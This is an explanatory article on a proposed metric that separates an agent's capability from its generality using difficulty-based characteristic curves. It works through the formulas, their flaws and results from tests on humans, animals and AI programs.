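# A generality metric that separates how capable an agent is from how general it is

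## Why separate capability from generality?

General intelligence ordinarily means the ability to do well in many kinds of situations. In *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence*, Hernández-Orallo, Loe and colleagues (2021) split that idea into two measurements of a single agent. Capability is how far up a scale of difficulty the agent gets, and generality is how completely it covers the tasks below that point. They claim that an agent can be high in one and low in the other, so a narrow specialist may be highly capable and a weak agent highly general.

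José Hernández-Orallo, Bao Sheng Loe, Lucy Cheke, Fernando Martínez-Plumed and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who proposed the metric, wanted it to work for any kind of test-taker. An agent here is whatever takes the test, such as a person, a rat, a program or a whole group. An item is one instance of a task. The agent either passes or fails it, or gets a score between 0 and 1.

Every real agent has a limited brain, energy or computing time, and what it uses on one kind of problem it cannot use on another. Taken strictly, then, "good at all tasks" describes no real agent. Hernández-Orallo (2018), in *I.G*, an earlier report on the same idea, concludes that on this reasoning every agent specialises in whatever its resources make easy, and comparing degrees of generality would be illusory. A sharper, mathematical version of the problem comes from the no-free-lunch theorems of David Wolpert and William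 Macready, which imply that if every possible problem is equally likely, no method does better on average than any other. Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo (2018), in *Analysing Results from AI Benchmarks*, reply that this assumption fails as soon as very difficult problems are less likely than easy ones. Games that people designed for people are already a selection of that sort.

The solution is to account for difficulty from the start. Under the 2021 definition, a fully general agent "covers all tasks up to an equivalent level of difficulty", where a task's difficulty depends on the resources needed to solve it. Failures above that level count against the agent's capability but not its generality. Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo illustrate this with two calculators. An ordinary pocket calculator fails on numbers too long for its display, but people still regard it as a general device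 for multiplication. They would not say the same of a calculator that multiplied only even numbers. Both fail on infinitely many multiplications, but the pocket calculator fails only beyond a certain size, while the even-number calculator already fails at 7 times 9.

Difficulty has to be defined by the resources a task requires. Otherwise, someone could label odd numbers "difficult", and the even-number calculator would count as perfectly general. A resource-based definition rules this out because multiplying 7 by 9 takes no more memory or steps than multiplying 8 by 6. Any judgment about generality is therefore only as sound as the difficulty scale it uses.

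The definition also covers a kind of agent that the usual vocabulary leaves out. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues consider an assistant that can do a wide range of simple things and nothing else, which would make it general but not very intelligent. It is the reverse of a savant, who is brilliant at a few things and helpless at others.

### What averages and variances hide

An average score cannot distinguish these cases. In an example constructed by Hernández-Orallo and colleagues, two agents take six tasks of four pass-or-fail items each, and both pass 15 of the 24 items, an average of 0.625. One, the steady agent, passes every item in three tasks, three items in another, and none in the remaining two. The items it fails are the hard ones. The other, the patchy agent, passes two or three items in every task, but sorting the items by subject matter reveals one domain in which it fails every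 item, including the easy ones.

Variance, which measures how much an agent's scores differ from task to task, ranks these two agents in the wrong order. Low variance seems to indicate generality because it means the scores are even. But the patchy agent has a variance of 0.016 and the steady agent 0.203, so the agent with the blind spot would count as more general.

One problem with variance is that it assumes scores are comparable across tasks, but 0.75 on one task may not be worth as much as 0.75 on another. Variance also depends on the units used. Hernández-Orallo (2019), in *AI Generality and Spearman’s Law of Diminishing Returns*, compares an agent that scores 3, 3, 2 and 3 with one that scores 6, 6, 4 and 6. The second agent's scores are double the first's, but their variance is four times as large. Dividing the standard deviation by the mean removes this difference, but it makes sense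 only on scales with a true zero.

The result also depends on how the items are grouped. If each of the 24 items in the example counts as a separate task, the two agents have the same variance, about 0.234, because the variance for pass-or-fail items equals *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the proportion passed. The variance therefore adds no information to the average. If the items are grouped by domain instead, the patchy agent has a zero where it had none before.

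Variance also fails to account for task difficulty. Nearly every agent does better on easy tasks than on hard ones, and variance penalises it for this normal behaviour. An agent that fails every task has zero variance, so it would be rated as general as possible.

### The g factor describes a population

Psychologists have studied general intelligence differently for over a century. Charles Spearman observed that people who did well on one mental test usually did well on others too. This pattern of positive correlations, called the "positive manifold", is among the most replicated findings in psychology. Spearman summarised it with a single statistical factor, *g*. *Individual Differences in Attention and Intelligence* reports that *g* typically accounts for 40–60% of the variance between people on intelligence tests.

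*g* is not a reliable measure of generality, even though the letter stands for "general". It summarises a table of results, with people in the rows and tests in the columns, and it can change when either the people or the tests change. This dependence is more extreme with software. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues point out that someone could make all the other agents the exceptions by adding to the population many copies of an odd program that solves only one small group of hard problems.

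Psychologists can also estimate a *g* score for one person, which measures how much of the common factor that person has but not how evenly they perform. The 2018 report gives results for two agents that both average 0.8. One scores 0.85, 0.75, 0.80, 0.85 and 0.75, and the other scores 1, 1, 0, 1 and 1. Two people can likewise have similar overall scores when one is fairly good at everything and the other excels at four things but cannot do the fifth.

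Many researchers also treat *g* as something at work inside each person, an interpretation that *Psychometric Network Analysis of the Hungarian WAIS* describes as both widely accepted and controversial. But a pattern across people need not hold within any one of them, as Schmiedek, Lövdén and colleagues (2020) showed in *Within-person structures of daily cognitive performance differ from between-person structures*. They gave 101 adults in their twenties and early thirties nine tasks of speed and memory on about 100 days. The *g* factor was much weaker in one person's daily ups and downs than in the differences between people. The researchers then removed long-term trends such as practice effects and tried to predict each person's good and bad days from the between-person pattern. For almost all the tasks, this worked no better than assuming that the person would perform at their own average.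 Daily fluctuation is different from generality, so the study does not test the 2021 metric.

The usual way of building tests also makes generality harder to measure. Test designers drop items that everybody passes or everybody fails, because they do not distinguish between people. Those items are useful for measuring generality, since they show whether an agent can succeed across the easy tasks. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues also blame this narrower selection of items for the long dispute over Spearman's law of diminishing returns, the hypothesis that *g* explains less of the variation among more able people.

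### Plotting success against difficulty

Item response theory, a family of statistical models from educational testing, does take difficulty into account. It estimates the difficulty of the items and the ability of the test-takers together, from one table of results. A common procedure starts with a guess at the abilities, finds the difficulties that fit them best, uses those to improve the ability estimates, and repeats until the estimates stabilize. Ability and difficulty are on the same scale, so if guessing plays no part, a person of ability 4 has a 50% chance of answering an item of difficulty 4 correctly.

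These models can describe an item with up to three numbers: its difficulty, how sharply it separates strong test-takers from weak ones, and how often a very weak one gets it right by luck. They usually describe the test-taker with only one, ability, and assume that the person's chance of success falls smoothly as the items get harder. Someone who does better on hard items than on easy ones fits the model badly, and psychometricians have devised many statistics to detect such people. Typical cases are a weak pupil who copied the hard answers from a neighbour and an excellent one who misread easy questions because their English was still poor. In Hernández-Orallo's view, treating poor generality as a defect in the data is one reason why nobody had measured it separately. The ability estimates also depend on the population that took the test, so they are hard to use for comparing agents as different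 as a rat and a program.

The 2021 paper keeps the plot without the model behind it. It gives each item a difficulty, preferably an intrinsic one, which comes from the item itself, such as the size of a maze, the noise in an image, or the number of things to remember. Where no such scale exists, it uses extrinsic difficulty, which comes from how other agents did. It then plots the agent's average success at each difficulty, from easiest on the left to hardest on the right. The resulting agent characteristic curve doesn't have to be smooth, or even fall as difficulty increases.

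The steady agent's curve starts high and drops sharply, while the patchy agent's stays nearly level because the neglected domain lowers its success rate at every difficulty. A perfectly general agent's curve would be a single step, with complete success up to some difficulty and complete failure after it. Capability is the area under the curve, and generality depends on how closely the curve resembles that step. The curve doesn't show why an agent's success is patchy. A program that gets a random 60% of items right, whatever their difficulty, has the same level curve as one that has mastered 60% of the subject matter and ignored the rest.

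### Why generality can pay

Hernández-Orallo and colleagues argue that limited resources, which had seemed to make generality impossible, favour it under certain conditions. For example, one species might be able to cope with two easy situations, and another with only a single, harder one. If all three situations are equally common and bring equal rewards, the first species is more likely to thrive.

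The 2018 report gives a numerical example of this. Suppose the effort needed to succeed at a task is proportional to its difficulty, and an agent that already passes every task up to difficulty 10 has another 10.5 units of effort to use. If it uses them on all the tasks between difficulty 10 and 11, which have an average difficulty of 10.5, it masters those tasks and gains one unit of capability. If it instead uses them on a speciality that makes up a tenth of the tasks, it can master that speciality up to difficulty 17.6, because the average difficulty between 10 and 17.6 is 13.8, and 13.8 × 7.6 × 0.1 is about 10.5. But it gains only 0.76 units of capability, a tenth of the 7.6 increase in difficulty. To gain a full unit this way, it would have to master the speciality up to difficulty 20, which would take 15 units of effort.

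Hard tasks take more resources than easy ones but count no more toward capability in this calculation. An agent therefore reaches any given capability with the fewest resources by solving all the easiest tasks before any harder ones, which produces the step-shaped curve of a fully general agent.

Hernández-Orallo also ran a simulation with 200 agents whose results on 200 items were random. Across all the agents, capability and generality had almost no correlation (−0.01). Keeping only the agents with a capability of at least 50% barely changed this (0.08). Keeping instead only the agents that had reached their capability with less than twice the minimum effort raised the correlation to 0.39, and applying both filters raised it to 0.62. This is an illustration more than independent evidence, because the formula for generality uses the same quantity that measures effort in the simulation.

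This argument assumes that all difficulties are equally likely and equally rewarded. If tasks in some hard speciality are common enough or rewarded highly enough, specialising is better. In the example, the specialist would do better once tasks in the speciality were more than about 1.4 times as common as other tasks of the same difficulty.

The assumption about the resources each ability needs may also be wrong. Hernández-Orallo cites a review of animal intelligence by Judith Burkart and colleagues, according to which a specialised adaptation may need much less additional brain tissue than an improvement in general ability. Such a specialist would achieve more with the same effort than the calculation allows. Unpredictable surroundings, however, favour generality. Where most tasks change within a few generations, no speciality is sure to stay useful, so a small brain is better used to cover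 the easy tasks of every kind. Hernández-Orallo expects specific, built-in skills to survive for problems that have stayed much the same throughout a species' history, such as navigating and eating, but not for foraging or hunting.

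## How are capability and generality calculated?

If ψ(*h*) is the height of the agent characteristic curve at difficulty *h*, capability, the area under the curve, is:

Ψ = ∫ ψ(*h*) d*h*

The integral adds up the agent's success at every difficulty from zero upward. Since ψ is a proportion, capability has the same units as difficulty. If difficulty is the number of things to remember, an agent that remembers up to twelve things perfectly and always fails beyond that has a capability of 12.

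With real test results, a tester groups the items into bands of similar difficulty, averages the agent's success in each band, joins the points into a curve and measures the area under it. Each stretch of the difficulty scale then counts equally, however many items it contains, unlike in an average score. Burden and Hernández-Orallo (2020), in *Exploring AI Safety in Degrees*, give the example of a simple learning program with an average score of 0.28 and a capability of 3.32. Adding more and more impossibly hard items would lower the average toward zero but leave the capability at 3.32.

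The area must be finite, but guessing can make it infinite. On a multiple-choice test with four options, an agent that guesses gets 25% right at every difficulty, so its area keeps growing as the difficulty scale extends. Hernández-Orallo suggests either setting a maximum difficulty or counting an item as solved only when the agent's success rate on it reaches some threshold.

On a smooth S-shaped curve, the point of steepest fall could serve as the capability and the steepness there as the generality. Real curves are often too jagged for this. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues therefore use a second quantity that, like the area, exists for a curve of any shape. This is the first moment, which weights each success by its difficulty:

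*M* = ∫ *h* · ψ(*h*) d*h*

A success at difficulty 9 adds three times as much to *M* as a success at difficulty 3. If effort is proportional to difficulty, *M* is the agent's total effort. The average difficulty of the agent's successes is *H* = *M*/Ψ, where Ψ is the agent's capability.

An agent with a perfect step succeeds at everything from 0 up to Ψ, so the average difficulty of its successes is the midpoint, Ψ/2. No other curve with the same area has a lower average, because the step agent has already passed all the easiest items. The quantity 2*H* − Ψ is therefore zero for a perfect step and positive for any other curve. Multiplying it by Ψ and taking the square root gives the spread:

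*S* = √((2*H* − Ψ) · Ψ) = √(2*M* − Ψ²)

The multiplication makes the result independent of the curve's position on the scale, and the square root returns it to units of difficulty. Generality is the reciprocal, Γ = 1/*S*, so a perfect step has infinite generality. Since a step of the same capability has a first moment of Ψ²/2, the squared spread is twice the agent's effort beyond the minimum. Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo had earlier based generality on the standard deviation of scores within each difficulty level. *On the Measure of a Model* (Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard, 2025) restates spread in a form that does not give zero for a perfect step.

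### Five agents on one scale

Suppose difficulty runs from 0 to 10. The first four agents below all have a capability of 5, and the fifth has a capability of 8.

| The agent's success | Ψ | *M* | *H* | *S* | Γ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passes everything up to 5 and nothing above | 5 | 12.5 | 2.5 | 0 | infinite |
| Declines in a straight line from 100% at 0 to 0% at 10 | 5 | 16.67 | 3.33 | 2.89 | 0.35 |
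| Passes 50% at every difficulty | 5 | 25 | 5 | 5 | 0.20 |
| Fails everything up to 5 and passes everything above | 5 | 37.5 | 7.5 | 7.07 | 0.14 |
| Passes everything up to 8 and nothing above | 8 | 32 | 4 | 0 | infinite |

For the straight decline, ψ(*h*) = 1 − *h*/10, and the first moment is 50 − 33.33 = 16.67. Doubling that and subtracting 5² gives 8.33, whose square root is 2.89.

On a test with evenly spaced items, the first four agents would all score 50%, but their spreads differ because they pass items of different difficulty. The fifth agent passes harder items than the first and also passes all the easier ones, so its capability is 8 rather than 5 and its generality is no lower.

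The same holds for curves that are not steps. Shifting a curve to the right by *k* units adds *k* to the capability and leaves the spread unchanged, provided the agent passes every item in the *k* units added on the left. If the straight decline began at difficulty 3 and ended at 13, the agent's capability would be 8 and the spread would still be 2.89. This works only if the test covers the curve's whole decline, so Hernández-Orallo and colleagues recommend including some items so easy that every agent passes them and others so hard that every agent fails.

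Moving successes from hard items to easier ones, without changing the area, always raises generality. This property is called compactness. If the agent that passes only the harder half failed the items between 9 and 10 and passed those between 0 and 1 instead, its capability would still be 5, but its spread would fall from 7.07 to 5.66. Repeating such swaps eventually produces the step at 5, where generality is at its maximum. For a given capability, generality is lowest when all of the agent's successes are at the hardest end of the scale.

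High generality also makes an agent predictable. A fully general agent that solves a task also solves every easier one, so one success at difficulty 5 is enough to predict success at difficulties 2 and 3. Between two fully general agents, the more capable one solves everything the other solves. Neither rule is guaranteed for agents that are not fully general. An agent that passes 60% of the items at each difficulty has a higher curve than one that passes 40%, but it may still fail some items that the other passes.

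### Normalised generality

Γ is awkward to compare across tests. It is infinite for a perfect step, and it depends on the unit of difficulty: if a tester measures the same items in units half as large, every spread doubles and every generality halves. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues therefore also define a normalised generality, γ, which compares an agent with three reference curves of the same capability on a scale that ends at difficulty *q*:

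- A step down, with every success at the easy end, has a squared spread of 0 and γ = +1.
- A constant curve, with the same success rate at every difficulty, has a squared spread of Ψ(*q* − Ψ) and γ = 0.
- A step up, with every success at the hard end, has a squared spread of 2Ψ(*q* − Ψ) and γ = −1.

For a capability of 5 on a scale up to 10, the three squared spreads are 0, 25 and 50. An agent that gets a random share of items right, regardless of difficulty, typically has a γ of about 0. The 2021 paper calls agents with a negative γ "abstruse" because they fail more often on easy items than on hard ones.

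The formula printed for γ, however, does not work for most agents. It first computes a normalised spread,

*s* = √((*S*² − *S*²<sub>const</sub>) / (*S*²<sub>max</sub> − *S*²<sub>const</sub>)),

where *S*<sub>const</sub> is the spread of the constant curve and *S*<sub>max</sub> that of the step up, and then sets γ = −*s*. For the straight decline, the fraction is (8.33 − 25)/25, or −0.67, which has no real square root. The same happens to every agent more general than the constant curve, including the perfectly general one that is supposed to get +1.

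A convention for the sign is missing. One possibility is to take the square root of 0.67 and then restore the sign, which gives the straight decline a γ of 0.82. Another is to leave out the square root, which gives 0.67. Both conventions put the three reference curves at +1, 0 and −1, rank agents in the same order, and give negative values to the same agents, but they produce different averages and correlations. A γ of 0.3 means a squared spread 9% below that of the constant curve under the first convention and 30% below it under the second. Neither the article nor the README file for the R code that Hernández-Orallo released in 2020 specifies which version produced the published values.

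### Spread as a standard deviation

When a curve starts at 1 and falls to 0 without ever rising, the spread *S* can be read as the standard deviation of the agent's breaking point, the difficulty at which it starts to fail. Suppose this point varies, and ψ(*h*) is the probability that it lies above *h*. By a standard result in probability, the area under the curve, Ψ, is then the average breaking point, and 2*M* is the average of its square. The variance is the average of the square minus the square of the average, or 2*M* − Ψ², and *S* is the square root of this.

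The straight decline, for example, corresponds to breaking points spread evenly between 0 and 10. Their average is 5 and their standard deviation is 10/√12, or 2.89, which matches the table.

Hernández-Orallo and colleagues prove this for a breaking point that follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) with an average μ well above zero and a standard deviation σ. The first moment is then (μ² + σ²)/2, so the capability is μ and the spread is σ. One such curve in the 2018 report has a capability of 10.50 and a spread of 1.99, so about two-thirds of that agent's breaking points lie between 8.5 and 12.5.

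An agent can have a negative γ only if its success rises with difficulty somewhere. If its success never rises, its spread is the standard deviation of its breaking points. For breaking points between 0 and *q* with a given average, that standard deviation is largest when they are all at 0 or *q*, which gives the constant curve. The agent that passes only the harder half has no breaking point, so its spread of 7.07 is not a standard deviation.

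### Lapses and blind spots

The curve does not show why the difficulty at which an agent starts to fail varies. The agent may be better at some kinds of task than others, or its attention may vary from moment to moment.

Psychometricians had already used the slope of the curve to measure such lapses. In 1977 J. Lumsden proposed a measure of "person reliability", which assumes that a person's ability varies during a test. If it varies normally with standard deviation σ, reliability is 1/σ. Generality in the normal case is also 1/σ, so the same number can describe how steady a person is or how completely they cover the easy tasks.

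Bell (1982), in *Person Fit and Person Reliability*, studied these slopes in the answers of 319 male final-year students in Western Australia to 40 reading-comprehension items. He compared the slopes with a measure of how badly each student fitted the Rasch model, the simplest item response model, in which everyone's curve has the same slope. The correlation was −0.84, so misfit was largely due to flatter curves. A further analysis put slope and ability on separate components. This supports describing a test-taker with two numbers, but it does not explain what makes a curve flat. All the items were of one type, and Bell notes that guessing may have contributed to the flatness.

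Person-fit statistics, which detect people whose answers do not fit the model, come close to measuring generality. Many compare a person's answers with the Guttman pattern, named after the sociologist Louis Guttman, in which the person passes every item up to some difficulty and fails all the harder ones. Guttman's model suits skills that build on each other, such as addition and then multiplication. An agent with maximum generality would produce this pattern, a perfect step, but it looks suspicious under the usual models. Bell mentions that one classification of misfit labels it "plodding" because the person behaves "too well".

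Tendeiro's *Package 'PerFit'* lists more than ten person-fit statistics, including one that counts "Guttman errors", which are pairs of items in which the person fails the easier item and passes the harder one. Such counts use only the order of the items by difficulty. Failing an item of difficulty 1 and passing one of difficulty 2 is one error, and so is failing at 3 and passing at 10, although the second pair affects spread much more. Hernández-Orallo points out that these counts match generality directly only when the items are evenly distributed across the scale. They are also used for a different purpose, to judge whether a pattern of responses is plausible given a model or the other people who took the test.

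Correlating an agent's successes with difficulty would be simpler still, but the correlation differs between perfect steps. On items evenly spaced in difficulty from 0 to 10, an agent that succeeds up to 5 and fails beyond it has a correlation of −0.87, while one that does the same at 8 has a correlation of −0.69, even though both are fully general.

To handle random lapses, the 2018 report replaces the agent's actual result on each item with its expected result, meaning its average over many attempts, before calculating the curve. It counts the item as accomplished if that average reaches a threshold, such as 70%. Suppose one agent passes every item on 80% of its attempts, while another always passes four kinds of item and always fails a fifth kind, which makes up 20% of the items at every difficulty. Without the threshold, both have a capability of 8 and a spread of 4 on a scale from 0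 to 10. With it, the first agent accomplishes every item and its capability rises to 10, while the second agent's numbers stay the same.

The threshold separates the two agents, but the result depends on where it is set. With a 90% threshold, the first agent would accomplish nothing. Hernández-Orallo accepts this, arguing that demanding greater consistency makes a task harder and in effect a different task.

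A more serious limit is that most tests give each item only once, so a pass may come from an agent that nearly always gets the item right or from one that was lucky. Even ten attempts leave considerable doubt. An agent with a 50% chance of passing an item has about a 17% chance of passing it at least seven times out of ten, and so appearing to reach the 70% threshold. People may also remember an item from one attempt to the next. The problem disappears only for agents that always give the same answer to the same item, such as deterministic programs.

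A single careless mistake can greatly increase an agent's spread. Suppose a fully general agent with a capability of 5 takes 20 items, each worth half a unit of difficulty, and carelessly fails the easiest one. Its capability falls only to 4.5, but its spread jumps from 0 to 2.12, most of the way to the 2.89 of the straight decline. On short tests, it can also be hard to tell from person-fit statistics how unusual a pattern is. Meijer and Sijtsma report in *Methodology Review* that under most models other than Rasch's, the statistics do not follow their theoretical distributions on tests of short or moderate length.

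The 2021 definition uses average success without the threshold, so lapses lower an agent's generality just as blind spots do. To tell them apart, a tester could check whether the failures cluster in one kind of item, but this requires grouping the items, which the metric was meant to avoid. Burden and Hernández-Orallo propose a separate measure of consistency, which they call control. In their example, a program moves around a grid toward a goal, and its control is higher the less its route varies. They calculate control only for grids where the program is very likely to succeed, and the calculation requires a record of the program's movements as well as its passes and failures.

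## What did the measurements on humans, animals and machines show?

Hernández-Orallo and colleagues calculated capability and generality for people, apes, monkeys, rats and programs, mostly from results that other researchers had already collected. They wanted to know whether the two numbers vary independently, and whether more capable agents tend to be less general. They found some highly capable specialists, but in most tests generality did not fall as capability rose. How much each finding means depends on the difficulty scale used.

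### Mazes and letter series

The largest test of individual people used Elithorn's perceptual mazes, puzzles from the 1950s. The person has to trace a route through a lattice that collects as many yellow dots as the maze allows. A maze's size, the density of its dots and the number of steps affect its difficulty. The researchers gave 496 people 23 mazes, with difficulties from 8.88 to 19.41.

The average normalised generality, γ, was 0.31, where 0 means that success does not depend on difficulty. γ was negative for 66 participants (13.31%), who did worse on the easy mazes than on the hard ones. The paper suggests that these people used strategies that suit only some mazes, such as grabbing the nearest dots or staying near the middle. With only 23 mazes per person, a few careless mistakes could also have made γ negative.

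Men were slightly more general than women on average (0.32 against 0.29), but a larger share of them had a negative γ (14.29% against 11.79%). Younger people were usually more general, and education made almost no difference. In a factor analysis of the same results, no factor explained more than 12.3% of the variance. Some individuals were nevertheless very general, which a factor analysis could not have revealed. The correlation between capability and γ was only 0.03.

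In the letter-series test, 48 people continued sequences of letters or filled in gaps in them. The difficulty of each of the 35 series came from Levin's Kt, a measure from the theory of computation. Kt is the smallest sum of a program's length and the logarithm of its running time, among all programs that could produce the series. This measure doesn't refer to human psychology, yet people's average γ was 0.45, so it predicted fairly well what they would find hard. More capable people were also somewhat more general, with a correlation of 0.36.

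The researchers added 12 programs. Six of them each answered every series with a single fixed letter, and all but one of these had low capability and low generality. The exception always answered "a", which was correct for a few easy series. MagicHaskeller, a system that writes small programs to fit examples and was not designed for letter series, scored near the middle of the human range on both capability and generality.

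Two programs based on arithmetic progressions, which move through the alphabet in regular steps, are the paper's clearest examples of capable specialists. Both did very well overall, with capabilities between 11 and 12, but they were less general than most of the people because they solved some hard series of the kind they were built for and failed simple ones that followed another pattern.

### Humans against machines

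The object recognition data came from a 2018 experiment by Rishi Rajalingham and colleagues, which covered 1,472 humans, five macaques and six artificial neural networks. Each subject saw a distorted picture of an object for a tenth of a second and then chose which of two clear pictures showed the same object. The amount of distortion determined the difficulty. Humans had the highest capability and generality, followed on both measures by GoogLeNet v3, one of the networks. On the easiest images, humans and macaques always scored above 0.6, which none of the networks did.

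Across the eight groups, the correlation between capability and γ was 0.92. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues warn that the design alone might have caused this. Because the range of difficulties was narrow, a highly capable group's curve would usually stay high and then drop steeply at the end, which means high generality. Later in the paper they attribute the correlation to pressure on resources, but eight pooled results cannot separate that explanation from the effect of the design.

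Machines were more general than people in a test of reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error which actions bring rewards. The researchers compared people with Q-learning, a simple reinforcement learning algorithm, over 140 experiments. The two groups had similar capability, but the algorithm's curve fell more steeply, which indicates greater generality.

Pooling complicates this comparison, because a group can be less general than any of its members. Suppose one person passes everything up to difficulty 3, another passes everything up to difficulty 7, and both fail everything beyond. Each has a spread of zero, but their average curve stays at 50% between 3 and 7, which gives the pair a spread of 2. If people differed from one another more than the runs of the algorithm did, the human curve would have been flatter for that reason alone.

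The paper concludes that humans tend to be more general than other animals and "present-day AI systems". Those systems date from 2021 or earlier and include image-recognition networks and programs written for letter puzzles, so the finding does not cover later ones. It also holds only within a single test. For example, people averaged a γ of 0.45 on letter series and rats averaged less on odours, but the tasks and difficulty scales differ, so these averages do not show that people are more general than rats.

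### Do rats have a memory limit?

In the odour span task, a rat must distinguish a new scent from those it has already smelled, as the number of earlier scents grows. Researchers often score the rat by "span length", the number of correct choices in a row before the first mistake, minus one. This score makes sense if a rat remembers perfectly up to some limit and fails beyond it, which would produce a step-shaped curve.

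Hernández-Orallo and colleagues checked this with data from 10 rats that had to remember up to 72 scents. They averaged sessions of different lengths and grouped the trials into bands of ten scents. The average γ was only 0.28, and most rats' curves were nearly level. Performance declined slightly, starting well before any supposed limit and continuing well after it. The researchers conclude that the idea of a fixed working-memory capacity is doubtful for this task.

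Guessing probably does not explain the whole result, although it could also flatten the curves, since a rat choosing between an old and a new scent is right half the time by chance. A rat that remembered perfectly for half the range and guessed from then on would still have a γ of at least 0.67. Its γ would fall to 0.28 only if it started guessing at about a dozen scents or fewer. Averaging is harder to rule out. If a rat's sharp limit moved from session to session, its average curve would slope gently even though each session contained a step.

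### Taking difficulty from other agents

The mazes, series, images and scents all have an intrinsic difficulty. Chess opponents and video games have no obvious scale like this, so the researchers used extrinsic difficulty, which is based on other agents' results. A chess opponent's difficulty was its final score in the tournament. In one analysis of Atari games, a program passed a game if it did at least as well as a human reference player, and a game counted as harder if more programs failed it.

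For most of the other tests, the researchers turned each task into a series of increasingly difficult items, one for each rank. A program that ranked above 15 others at a game passed the 15 easiest items and failed the rest. For the Primate Cognition Test Battery, a set of tasks for comparing apes with humans, they based a similar series on a reference distribution of scores.

| Test | Agents | Source of difficulty | Average γ | Correlation of γ with capability |
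|---|---|---|---|---|
| World Computer Chess Championship, Reykjavik 2005 | 12 programs | Opponent's final score | 0.73 | 0.09 |
| 45 Atari games | 23 AI systems and a human reference | Share of systems below the human | 0.88 | −0.01 |
| The same Atari games | The same | Ranks | 0.83 | −0.17 |
| 49 games from a general video-game competition | 23 AI systems | Ranks | 0.78 | 0.02 |
| Five physical-cognition tasks | 53 orangutans | Ranks | 0.74 | 0.13 |
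| Primate Cognition Test Battery | Humans, chimpanzees and orangutans | Reference distribution | 0.91 | 0.14 |

The table here leaves out the 2015 chess championship in Leiden because the paper's values for it, 0.41 and 0.32, are probably a copying error. They are the same as the values for the letter series, and they contradict the statement in a figure caption that the programs in Leiden were more general on average than those in Reykjavik.

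All the averages in the table are higher than those for the mazes, letter series, object recognition and odour memory, which run from 0.28 to 0.54. Part of the difference comes from using ranks as difficulty levels. An agent then passes the lower levels of every task and fails the higher ones, so its success can never rise with difficulty and its γ cannot be negative. Its spread is the standard deviation of its ranks across tasks. This is close to the variance measure that the paper rejects, although ranks avoid the problem of scores that are not comparable.

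The other extrinsic scales have a similar bias. If a game counts as harder because fewer programs pass it, then average success across those programs must fall as difficulty rises. In chess, every win takes rating points from the opponent, which makes that opponent look easier.

Extrinsic scales, like *g*, depend on a population, so including many copies of one odd program would make the games it plays badly look harder for everyone. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues point out that a tester can take the difficulties from one population and apply them to a new agent. The new agent then can't change its own scale, but the scale still depends on the agents used to produce it.

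### Spearman's law, old and new

Spearman's law of diminishing returns originated in a comparison of two groups of people who had taken several mental tests, one of normal ability and one of low ability. As Hernández-Orallo recounts in the 2019 paper, the average correlation between tests was 0.47 in the normal group and 0.78 in the low-ability group. The *g* factor therefore explained less of the variation among the more able people.

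Later researchers found the same pattern in larger samples. *Diminishing returns as a function of the association between within-individual average performance* summarises a study that divided 10,535 Irish schoolchildren by their verbal reasoning scores. A single component explained 36.2% of the variance in seven other subtests among the high scorers and 43.6% among the low scorers. Douglas Detterman and Mark Daniel suggested that a weakness in some central mental process limits every skill that relies on it, so people with such a weakness perform at a similar level across skills, while other people's performance can vary from one skill to another.

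Critics replied that the tests might create the effect. When Gerard Fogarty and Lazar Stankov gave harder problems to the more able group and easier ones to the less able group, the effect disappeared, and the correlations were higher in the more able group. Arthur Jensen pointed out that more able groups usually vary less, which leaves less variation for *g* to explain. Sorjonen and Melin (2020), in *Diminishing returns as a function of disturbance*, produced the pattern in a simulation just by letting factors such as illness, low motivation or confusion about language lower some people's scores more than others'.

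The evidence from people is still mixed. Blum and Holling's (2017) *Spearman's law of diminishing returns. A meta-analysis* combined 408 studies from a hundred years of research. According to *Sources of Artifacts in SLODR Detection*, the meta-analysis confirmed the overall tendency, but only just over half of the studies directly supported the law, and the effect does not seem strong.

Hernández-Orallo and colleagues restate the law as a claim that the more capable individuals in a sample have a lower γ. Leaving out Leiden, nine of their twelve correlations are positive and three are negative, and they conclude that the results do not support the law in this form. The best evidence for this comes from the mazes. The correlation for 496 people was 0.03, with a 95% confidence interval from about −0.06 to 0.12, so any diminishing returns are probably small. The correlation for the 10 rats was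 0.16, but its interval runs from about −0.5 to 0.7, which makes it almost uninformative.

These correlations do not test Spearman's original law, which can hold even if everyone is equally general. Suppose every person has a perfect step-shaped curve, and the test has items up to difficulty 10. People whose limits lie between 2 and 8 will get different scores, and those who do well on one part of the test will do well on the others. People whose limits lie between 9 and 15 will pass nearly everything, so the parts of the test will have little variation to share. The *g* factor will look weaker in the more able group, although γ is +1 for everyone. Hernández-Orallo made essentially this argument in the 2018 report, and added that the difference would vanish if each group had items matched to its ability.

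Conversely, a group could have low individual generality and a strong *g* factor. If everyone's curve is level but some curves are higher than others, everyone has a γ of 0, yet tests made of randomly chosen items will still correlate strongly.

Research on the original law still measures *g* across people. For example, *Differentiation in Cognitive Abilities Beyond g* tests whether the influence of *g* on test scores weakens as *g* rises. Hernández-Orallo's 2019 paper also compared groups, but of software agents instead of people, and did not find the law either.

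A positive correlation between capability and γ may result from selection, as it did in the 2018 simulation of random agents. Hernández-Orallo repeated that simulation with agents whose success fell steadily as the items got harder, and allowed them at most 25% more effort than the minimum. The correlation was 0.06 without selection, 0.09 after selecting for capability, 0.42 after selecting for low effort and 0.67 after selecting for both. Evolution and software design both favor high performance and low resource use, so more capable people or programs could be more general for the same reason.

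### How far the results depend on the scale

A tester who uses an intrinsic difficulty scale still has to choose how to measure difficulty. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues show this with the iris data, a standard machine learning exercise in which a program assigns 150 flowers to three species from the length and width of their petals and sepals. They took the answers of 419 classifiers and measured the difficulty of each flower in two ways. One was the proportion of the ten most similar flowers that belonged to a different species. The other was the number of steps a decision tree took to classify the flower.

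| | Neighbours of another species | Depth in the decision tree |
|---|---|---|
| Average γ | 0.75 | 0.84 |
| Correlation of γ with capability | −0.32 | 0.11 |
| Most capable classifier | A neural network | A linear discriminant |
| Most general classifier (lowest spread) | A decision tree combined with naive Bayes | A support vector machine |

Both columns use the same classifiers and the same answers. The paper's only sizeable sign of diminishing returns appears with the neighbour scale but not with the tree scale. The negative correlation is also a poor summary, because the points form a U shape when capability is plotted against spread.

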